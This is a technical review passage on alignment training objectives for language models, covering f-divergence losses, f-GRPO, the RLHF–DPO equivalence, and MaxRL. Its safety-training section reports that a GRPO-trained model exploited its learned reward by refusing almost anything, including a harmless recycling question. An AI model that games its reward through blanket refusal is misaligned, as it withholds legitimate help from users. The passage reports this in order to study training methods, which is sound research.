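- For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with g(r̂) = log(2σ(r̂)), the loss becomes −E_p[log σ(r̂)] − E_q[log σ(−r̂)] plus a constant. This is the loss of a classifier that labels single answers good or bad, and a method called BCO uses it.
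- For total variation, f*(t) = t between −½ and ½. With g(r̂) = σ(r̂) − ½, the loss is E_q[σ(r̂)] − E_p[σ(r̂)]. This is KTO's loss, leaving out its constants, weights and moving reference point.
- For the KL divergence, a slightly tighter version of the bound gives −E_p[r̂] + log E_q[exp(r̂)]. Haldar and colleagues proposed this as a new method, KLDO.

DPO fits less neatly because it compares answers in pairs. In Haldar and colleagues' conference slides, it corresponds to a special "DPO-induced" divergence instead of a standard one.

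### Do safe and harmful prompts separate?

In safety-trained models, the hidden representations of harmful prompts cluster separately from those of safe prompts, whereas in base models the two overlap. Haldar and colleagues say their framework explains this difference.

The explanation is easiest to see with *compliance–refusal* data, where the good answer is to help with a safe prompt and to refuse a harmful one. A policy that makes good answers more likely has to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, so it implicitly classifies prompts as safe or harmful. The theorem concerns only the probabilities of answers, so concluding that the hidden representations will form separate clusters also requires an assumption about how networks store this distinction.

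The slides list the clusters as the motivation for the work and cite two earlier papers that had observed them and linked them to robustness. By the standard of novelty used here, the framework accommodates the separation, which does not count as a new prediction.

It does make a more specific prediction, that compliance–refusal data should cause more separation than ordinary preference data. In preference data both answers may be helpful, and one is simply better, so the model has less need to recognise harmful prompts. Haldar and colleagues measured separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are here the distributions of the two groups' representations. The distance is zero if the distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives distances of 9.19 with compliance–refusal data and 3.34 with preference data for a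 Qwen model, and 5.75 and 4.53 for a Llama model.

This result counts as *prediction supported*, but the test was undemanding. Anyone who expects a model to learn from its data would predict, even without a theory of divergences, that explicit examples of refusal help it recognise harmful prompts.

The summary also reports a correlation of −0.82 between separation and the success rate of attacks from SALAD, a benchmark of harmful prompts. But separation cannot reliably replace testing. In later experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, two training methods produced separations of 6.0 and 6.3, but SALAD attacks succeeded 68% of the time against one model and 17% against the other.

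The case for KLDO was that the KL divergence responds strongly to large differences between good and bad answers, while DPO's divergence levels off. KLDO had the best average rank across five models, 1.4 compared with 1.6 for BCO and 3.8 for DPO. The advantage over DPO fits this argument, but the advantage over BCO is too small to be much evidence about the choice of divergence.

### From pairs to rewards and rankings

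RL on checkable answers uses rewards instead of labelling answers as chosen or rejected. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) treats answers with above-average rewards as good and those with below-average rewards as bad. Its method, f-GRPO, samples a group of answers as GRPO does, corrects for how often the current policy writes each one, and applies the loss above. It also scales each answer's contribution by the size of its advantage, a practical change that speeds up learning.

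The idea of estimating a divergence means little here. No answer can be both above and below average, so the good and bad distributions never overlap, and the divergence between them is always at its maximum, whatever the question or the policy. The paper's theorem reduces this divergence to a constant.

The theory predicts that f-GRPO will improve faster than GRPO. With unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, each round of f-GRPO leaves only above-average answers. GRPO's optimum for one round is proportional to π_ref exp(advantage/β), which keeps some below-average answers. If the policy and the reference model both have a pass rate of 25% and β = 1, one round would raise the policy's pass rate to 77% with GRPO and to 100% with f-GRPO.

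Haldar and colleagues trained two mathematics models on three datasets with six divergences and ranked the results on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 36 cases, f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO. The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the idealised theory suggests. For the smaller model trained on one of the harder datasets, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the f-GRPO variants scored 61.2% to 61.9%. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, five of the six variants scored below GRPO.

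The safety training had to use a learned reward, and the model trained with GRPO exploited it by refusing almost anything, including a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The paper's hybrid method, f-HAL, combines f-GRPO with the loss on recorded good and bad answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the hybrids scored 53 to 66 overall, compared with 38 for GRPO. But training on the recorded answers alone gave 51 to 66, so most of the improvement came from those answers.

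Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend the method to rankings of several answers. Higher-ranked answers count more often as good and lower-ranked ones more often as bad. With only two answers, the loss is the same as before. They trained models on rankings of five answers and used two of the divergences, total variation and KL(bad‖good), in the main comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' answers against those of the untrained model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won 81% of comparisons when trained with total variation, 70% with KL(bad‖good) and 57% with a version of DPO for rankings. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 55%, 51% and 49%.

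### What the choice of divergence rules out

The f-GRPO paper does not single out a best divergence, and says that different choices may behave differently in training with limited data. The framework therefore seems compatible with any divergence performing best, but its formula for the optimal policy predicts that the optimal implicit reward depends only on t = p/q, the ratio of an answer's frequency among good answers to its frequency among bad ones.

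Suppose A, B and C make up 20%, 30% and 50% of good answers and 50%, 25% and 25% of bad ones. Their good-to-bad ratios are then 0.4, 1.2 and 2. The table shows the policy the formula gives at β = 1, starting from the usual reference model. It also shows the results of safety training on recorded answers with the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Divergence | Optimal reward | Policy for A, B, C | Separation | SALAD attacks that succeeded |
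|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(good‖bad) | log t + 1 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 8.3 | 56.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon | log t | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 9.1 | 54.0% |
| KL(bad‖good) | log t | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 14.3 | 8.8% |
| Hellinger | ½ log t | 0.45, 0.39, 0.17 | 10.9 | 38.7% |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | 0.13, 0.33, 0.54 | 17.3 | 16.2% |
| Total variation | +∞ or −∞ | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 13.5 | 39.0% |

The two KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon should all lead to the same policy, since adding 1 to every reward changes nothing after normalisation. But in the experiment, the share of successful attacks ranged from 9% to 57% across the three. Results also differed in the ranking experiments. On the smallest model, the correlation between the model's ranking of answers and the correct one was 0.16 with KL(bad‖good), 0.10 with Jensen–Shannon and 0.09 with KL(good‖bad).

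Methods that estimate the same divergence can still give different results. KTO and the total variation loss in the table both estimate total variation, but KTO had a lower separation (6.0 compared with 13.5) and a higher attack success rate (68% compared with 39%).

As a claim about trained models, the formula's prediction is therefore a *prediction refuted*. The formula assumes that some policy can supply the best possible score T, which is one assumption that may have failed. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, exp(r̂/β) must average 1 under the reference model. In the example, a reward of log t gives an average of 0.8, so no policy over these three answers can have that implicit reward. DPO avoids this problem because constants cancel within each pair, but these losses score good and bad answers separately.

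Limited data and incomplete training could also be responsible. If so, the gap between the two KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon should shrink as the dataset grows. An experiment could check this by changing only the number of examples.

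## Reward-model training followed by RL as maximum likelihood

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO return the same policy under certain assumptions. They then ran a careful experiment in which the two methods returned different policies, and investigated why.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference model and sets β = 1. Direct training then treats log π(y) as the reward of answer y and adjusts π to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF fits an explicit reward r to the same choices, then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly the same functions as log π, and that every optimisation finds its optimum. The proof takes two steps:

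1. Both methods start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The reward model's r equals log π for the policy that direct training finds.
2. The best policy for r in the RL stage is proportional to exp(r), which is that same policy.

If people's choices follow rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C, direct training gives the answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The logarithms of these probabilities are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. A reward model restricted to log-probabilities learns these logarithms as its rewards, and the RL stage turns them back into the original probabilities.

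Swamy and colleagues also describe the theorem geometrically. *Projecting* onto a set means finding its closest member, here measured by a KL divergence. Direct training projects the data onto the set of policies, using KL(data‖model). RLHF projects the data onto the set of reward models in the same way, then projects the result onto the set of policies with the order of the arguments reversed, KL(policy‖target). If the two sets match, the result of the first projection is already a policy, so the second projection changes nothing.

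A second theorem covers DPO with a reference model. It also requires that the network can express the policies that would be optimal if the network had no limits. Both theorems hold for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. They show only that the methods share their optima, not which policy either method will find when many fit the comparisons equally well.

There is also an argument from information theory that the second stage of RLHF is wasted computation. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about them than the comparisons do. Using it to score the policy's new answers doesn't collect any new human judgments.

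### Self-play as supervised fine-tuning

A related theorem concerns SPIN, a 2024 method that learns from example answers without comparisons. SPIN treats each example as the chosen answer and a fresh sample from the policy as the rejected one, then applies the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues analyse a linear version, which drops the log σ and raises log π for the example and lowers it for the sample.

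The average gradient of this version has two parts. One is the ordinary gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the examples. The other is the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples, which is zero:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The policy produces likely answers more often, so it also pushes them down more often, and the effects cancel on average. If a policy picks one of two answers with probability σ(θ) and θ starts at 0, each sample moves θ by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so the updates are noisy but average to zero.

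The two methods therefore have the same expected gradient, which is a stronger result than sharing an optimum and needs no assumption about what the network can express. The result doesn't cover SPIN with the usual DPO loss, because that loss weights each pair by how the policy currently ranks it, so the cancellation can fail. For the linear version, the theorem predicts no average benefit over supervised fine-tuning when the steps are small. Swamy and colleagues did not train any SPIN models to test this.

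### The gap that should not exist

They did test the main theorem, using Pythia models (a family of small open language models) to summarise Reddit posts. They tried to remove every difference between the methods except the reward model and the fresh samples:

1. They fine-tuned a model on about 117,000 example summaries.
2. For offline training, they ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons.
3. For online training, they took the same fine-tuned model, added one linear layer and trained it as a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became a new pair for DPO.

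The loss, the settings and the number of updates were the same for both. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to a 2026 conference gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
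| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training wins by about 6 points when both methods start from the fine-tuned model. The March 2025 version of the paper reports a larger gap of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. The conference submission leaves that result out. With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

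Swamy and colleagues also scored the models on the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with a KL penalty. Adding a round of online training to the offline DPO model improved this score too, so the gain doesn't seem to come from using GPT-4o as the judge.

The equivalence is therefore a *prediction refuted* as a claim about trained models. One of its assumptions, exact optimisation, certainly fails, since a second pass raised the offline score. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation was equally imperfect for both methods and so is unlikely to explain the difference.

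### Rival explanations

A policy may learn more from judgments of its own answers than from judgments of other models' answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data could explain the gap by itself, which led them to emphasise the policy's own samples. They also found that offline training made policies good at classifying pairs of answers but worse at writing them, while online training did the reverse.

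Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how the policy's own samples help when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, one could calculate the best policy from that reward model without any samples. This argument only concerns what information the samples add, so fresh samples might still help a network that trains for a limited time.

Another explanation is that the KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is an average over the policy's own answers, which an offline method never samples. Offline training can therefore satisfy the DPO loss while moving probability to answers that appear in no comparison, as in the earlier example where answer B ended up with 98%. Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a theorem, which, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), shows that DPO needs data covering everything a policy might write,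 while online RL needs only partial coverage. Their hybrid method, HyPO, trains on offline comparisons but uses fresh samples for the KL penalty, and outperforms purely offline methods.

Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but argue that it doesn't explain all of it. Adding such a penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap. SimPO, which has no reference model, still does well on several benchmarks, and online training does better even on tasks where staying near the reference model matters little. Their own experiment also used the same regulariser for both methods, but this is a weak argument because, on Song's account, the same regulariser works better when the data come from the policy itself.

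Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem, with extra local minima. But they compared DPO with PPO, and the Pythia experiment shows a gap between online and offline training even when both use the DPO loss. A subtler version of the argument is that redundant data can save computation, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added posts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Further redundant samples barely helped, but the original ones may already have provided most of the benefit.

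Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, using summaries only from the fine-tuned model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, and a further round of online training raised this to 65.2%, so the benefit did not depend on varied data. However, online training that started from the fine-tuned model reached only 58.8%. This was 2 points above offline DPO, compared with 6 points on the human comparisons, as one would expect if offline training had suffered from learning on other models' answers. Swamy and colleagues consider the small gap unsurprising because online training here only relabels the same kind of summaries, less accurately.

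The last of these explanations is that explicit reward models generalise better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward on the same comparisons and measured the likelihood of held-out human choices:

| Reward | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Log-probabilities without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

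The three rewards finished in the same order when each was used to pick the best of 25 summaries. The explanation therefore fits but is incomplete. Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers does not explain why the explicit reward was better even on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind.

### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that judging an answer is simpler to learn than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only needs to learn that routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to go from every square.

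The hypothesis also assumes that networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Under this assumption, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward, and the second finds the optimal policy for it. In effect, RLHF searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies its network can express. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would match RLHF if engineers could restrict it to the smaller set and the network could express every policy in that set. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

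This may seem to contradict the equivalence theorem, in which rewards and policies determine each other. But translating one into the other can be hard. In the soft Bellman equations, the value of adding token a to text s is

Q(s,a) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over all answers y that begin with s and a.

Computing a policy from a reward requires this sum over every possible ending, whereas computing it from Q takes one exponentiation per token. DPO fits the probabilities of individual tokens, so it has to learn the result of the sum from the comparisons. The two methods still have the same optima, but when many functions fit a limited dataset, fitting a reward model and fitting a policy may produce different ones.

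Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that rewards are simpler in this task by varying the size of the reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 25 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. A larger reward model also didn't help a small policy. This suggests that a small network is enough to represent the reward, although noisy human labels could also stop larger reward models from doing better.

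### Two tasks where the gap should vanish

The hypothesis fits the earlier experiments, but Swamy and colleagues had seen most of those results before proposing it. They therefore looked for tasks where checking is no simpler than writing, since the hypothesis predicts that online training has no advantage there.

One way is to make writing easier. If an answer is a single token, there are no possible continuations to sum over, and the policy follows directly from the rewards. Swamy and colleagues approximated the single-token case with two-word summaries, using GPT-4o to write and rank the training pairs and to judge the results.

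The other way is to make checking harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. The models aren't given the reference, so a perfect reward model would have to encode the reference for every post. But a model that encoded all the references could also write perfect summaries by copying them.

In each case, the researchers added a round of online training to a 1.4-billion-parameter offline DPO model.

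| Task | Offline DPO | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

Both results count as *prediction supported*. The two-word test used 6,000 posts, enough to detect a gap much smaller than the one for ordinary summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, a second pass of offline DPO raised the score to 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

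The tests are less severe than they look, however, because many things can stop a method from helping. A reward model without access to the reference will predict ROUGE-L badly, and training against a bad reward would bring no gain under almost any hypothesis. In the two-word test, the policy's 25 samples were only two words long and drawn at low temperature, so many may have been identical, leaving little contrast between the best and the worst. A sharper experiment would use tasks where the hypothesis predicts an unusually large gap. Swamy and colleagues expect one on tasks that need long-range planning, such as those AI agents perform, but did not test this.

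The evidence also comes mainly from one task, and the policies have at most 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged nearly all the results, and in some tests it also labelled the training data.

In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, an implicit reward model learned to check answers without learning to generate them, which is a problem for the proposed mechanism. They argue that implicit rewards depend too heavily on particular words. This could explain why DPO's reward predicted human choices less well in the Pythia experiment, without reference to the difficulty of writing. But they did not compare online with offline training, so their result counts against one part of the hypothesis and does not explain the performance gap between the two.

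### DPO as a misspecified estimator

A statistical model is *misspecified* if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee argue in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that DPO usually has this problem. A real network can express only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. DPO finds the expressible reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. These weights can determine the result, but only if the true reward is not expressible.

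Their example has three answers and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The answers A, B and C again have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but they start with equal probabilities. The policy chooses them in proportion to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so raising the probability of B always lowers that of C. With β = 1, the implicit reward of B exceeds that of A by θ. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO learns the correct difference of 1 by setting θ = 1, which makes C the least likely answer even though it has the highest reward.

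| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

DPO can thus leave the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. This can happen even when the reference model gives every answer a good chance, so the wide coverage in Song's theorem isn't enough to prevent it. RLHF uses the same limited policy but does better because it maximises the average reward directly, provided that its reward model can express the true rewards.

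Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number to each training answer's implicit reward. A penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that would not change the policy RLHF finds. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy applies when β is large and the policy stays near its starting point.

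They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The better of two other DPO variants scored 32.6%. The analysis led to a new method that beat its baselines, but the main comparisons leave out RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF's policy. The extra numbers could also help by letting the loss fall with less change to the policy.

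### When each method should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what should happen with unlimited data, depending on what the two networks can express:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either may win; equal if both can express the same rewards |

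The last entry matters for the Pythia experiment, because misspecification alone should not favour RLHF if a reward model and a policy with the same underlying network can express the same rewards. But explicit and implicit rewards take different forms, and nobody has shown that both forms can express the same functions.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) by freezing some of its layers to weaken the policy or the reward model. As predicted, RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. The test was easy to pass, because in the first case RLHF trained on the same reward that was used for scoring. The researchers also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model, but DPO won there even when PPO trained on the true reward.

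They also prove that Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis holds in at least one setting. The model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. If the reward model is fitted on the assumption that few features matter, its error shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The policy's choice of first token also depends on which second tokens could follow, so nearly all the features matter. Once n is large, no method of fitting the policy can get the error below about d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 14 times the reward model's.

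In that proof, both errors shrink as the data grow. If DPO lags because policies are harder to learn, its deficit should disappear with enough comparisons, but the deficit should remain if its network can't express the true reward. The roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points in the Pythia experiment fits the second explanation better. Swamy and colleagues respond that reward models may become more complicated as the data grow, and that closing the gap would probably take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. This makes their hypothesis hard to test on that dataset.

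Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that the explicit reward began to outperform DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This fits the first explanation, but in this experiment they measured the quality of the rewards, not the quality of the answers the trained policies wrote.

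## RL on right-or-wrong answers as reweighted success probability

Maximum likelihood also appears in RL on checkable answers, where the data are a checker's verdicts instead of human comparisons. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) showed that several popular algorithms increase the average of h(p) over the training questions, where p is a question's pass rate and h is an increasing function. The algorithms differ only in their choice of h.

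### Finding the function behind an algorithm

For each sampled answer y, these algorithms multiply ∇log π(y), the gradient of its log-probability, by a number that depends on the checker's verdicts. They then move the parameters along the average of these products. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the reward as the multiplier, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), the expected update is the sum of ∇π(y) over all correct answers. That sum is ∇p, the gradient of the success probability, so the objective is h(p) = p.

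Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the correct ones. Correct answers make up a fraction p of the samples, so the expected update is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. With a limited number of samples, there may be no correct answer to learn from, so h only approximates log p.

In a very large group, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts is p, and the standard deviation it divides by is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p makes no difference on average, because ∇log π(y) averages zero over the policy's own answers. The expected update is therefore

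∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p)∇p, so GRPO's h must have the derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function 2 arcsin √p has it:

h′(p) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

This leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves h towards plain p.

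They also show how to derive an algorithm from a chosen objective h. Suppose the policy writes M answers and, for the answer being scored, s of the other M − 1 are correct. If the multiplier for a correct answer exceeds the multiplier for a wrong one by h′(s/(M − 1)), the objective approaches h as M grows. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation in GRPO gives roughly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the objective.

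### Which questions count most

The derivative h′(p) is the weight that an algorithm puts on raising the pass rate of a question.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 2 | about 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | about 10 | 2 | about 10 |

REINFORCE gives equal weight to a gain in pass rate on every question. Rejection sampling gives much more weight to gains on hard questions. GRPO gives more weight to gains on questions that the policy almost never solves and, less sensibly, on those it almost always solves.

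Li and colleagues' analysis of GRPO as a classifier is consistent with this, although their weight, √(p(1 − p)), is largest for questions of medium difficulty. Their weight multiplies the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, while Davis and Recht's multiplies ∇p. Since ∇p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of that gap, multiplying Davis and Recht's weight by p(1 − p) gives Li and colleagues' weight. On Li and colleagues' scale, REINFORCE has a weight of p(1 − p), GRPO √(p(1 − p)) and rejection sampling 1 − p. At p = 0.01 these are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.99. GRPO's weight for such a hard question is about 10 on Davis and Recht's scale, but this only partly makes up for how slowly the question's pass rate responds to training.

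### The case for not caring about h

Davis and Recht "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity". With a single question, every increasing h gives the same optimization problem. With many questions, algorithms with different h still share an optimum if the model is expressive enough to put all its probability on correct answers to each question.

Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between logistic regression's log loss and the support vector machine's hinge loss. If a straight boundary can separate two classes perfectly, minimising either loss finds one that does. With enough data, the two losses also give comparable classifiers in general, and which one works better depends on the task. Davis and Recht expect the same of different choices of h.

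Their argument requires a model that can answer every question. Suppose a limited model can reach pass rates of either 0.9 and 0.1 on two questions or 0.5 and 0.4. The first option scores higher under REINFORCE, because its average pass rate is 0.50 against 0.45, and it also scores higher under GRPO. The second scores higher under rejection sampling, because its average log p is −0.80 against −1.20. Stopping training early can produce similar differences even in a model that could eventually answer everything, and Davis and Recht acknowledge that h may affect how the optimisation proceeds.

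### Maximum likelihood from pass@k

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right objective is log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and that ordinary RL only approximates this objective. Supervised learning trains classifiers this way, by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. But when a language model reasons before answering, nobody can compute p exactly, because it is the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer. On their account, engineers use RL to work around this problem.

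Their derivation starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Keeping the first T terms gives a question the weight (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

The estimator is simpler than the series suggests. For each question, the policy writes N answers, of which K are correct. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π(y) over the correct answers and divides by N. Maximum Likelihood RL, or MaxRL, divides by K, and skips the question if K is zero. To see what this estimates, note that at least one answer is correct with probability pass@N. Given that, the average of ∇log π(y) over the correct answers has the expected value ∇log p. The expected update is

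pass@N × ∇log p = ∇p × (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p,

which is exactly the series cut off after N terms. With REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce the noise in the update. With MaxRL, they also change the objective, bringing it closer to log p.

Up to this point MaxRL is the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht had analysed, and their formula for h with M samples equals the truncated series plus a constant. Tajwar and colleagues add a baseline to reduce noise. In code, the change to GRPO is one line, because the advantage becomes

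A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (mean reward).

With one correct answer out of four, the correct answer gets +3 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO would give them +1.73 and −0.58. With three correct out of four, each correct answer gets +0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. Dropping the baseline when every answer is wrong removes one term from the series, so the cut-off is N − 1.

With few samples, the objective is still far from log p. With 16 answers per question, as in the largest experiments, MaxRL's weight at p = 0.01 is about 14 instead of 100, and GRPO's is about 4 instead of 10.

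### The experiments

Tajwar and colleagues first trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where they could compute the exact likelihood for comparison. The RL versions sampled labels from the classifier's own probabilities and trained only on whether each guess was right. With about 1,000 guesses per image, MaxRL did about as well as ordinary supervised training. GRPO improved with more guesses but stayed behind. REINFORCE learned almost nothing, because an untrained classifier is right only about once in a thousand guesses. MaxRL's result is a *prediction supported*, since the theorem concerns expected gradients and noise could have kept MaxRL from matching supervised training. As the rescaled weights imply, MaxRL's gradients were largest on hard images and GRPO's on images of medium difficulty.

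The researchers next trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve 17 × 17 mazes, using a pool of a million mazes so that none had to be repeated. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The result for 4 attempts is hard to attribute to maximum likelihood, because MaxRL's weights can then be no larger than 3. Giving hard mazes slightly more weight seems to have been enough to outperform RLOO.

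To test the opposite case, where data is scarce, they trained SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, for 50 passes over the school math problems in GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. The table gives percentages from this experiment and from a smaller maze experiment with more baselines. PKPO trains directly on pass@k, here with k = 16.

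| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| Differential smoothing | 50.0 | 58.7 | 31.4 | 52.3 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat PKPO by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K at pass@16, which PKPO optimises, and beat RLOO at pass@1, which RLOO optimises. MaxRL's different optimum cannot explain these results. Its advantage at pass@1 must come from noise or from effects that build up over many steps, because the gradient of the average pass rate is by definition the direction that raises that average fastest for one small step of a given length. One such effect is visible in the training data. GRPO and RLOO drove most GSM8K questions to pass rates of 0 or 1, which leave nothing to learn from, while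 MaxRL kept more questions in between. In all the language-model experiments, MaxRL also produced at least one correct answer to more of the training questions.

The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had better pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model.

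The claim of "up to 20×" better test-time scaling comes from comparing how many answers each model in these runs has to write to reach the same pass@k. GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many as MaxRL on the four main benchmarks, and up to 20.5 times as many on four others. At large k, pass@k rises very slowly with more samples, so a lead of a few points can correspond to a large ratio in the number of answers needed. The comparison also assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, which exists for formal proofs but not for most questions people ask.

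Without a checker, one can use the model's most common answer among several thousand attempts. By that measure, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model still beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. It scored 74.0% against 72.4% on MATH-500, and answered one more question out of 30 correctly on each of two AIME competitions. The gap was larger on BeyondAIME, where MaxRL scored 14% and GRPO 7%.

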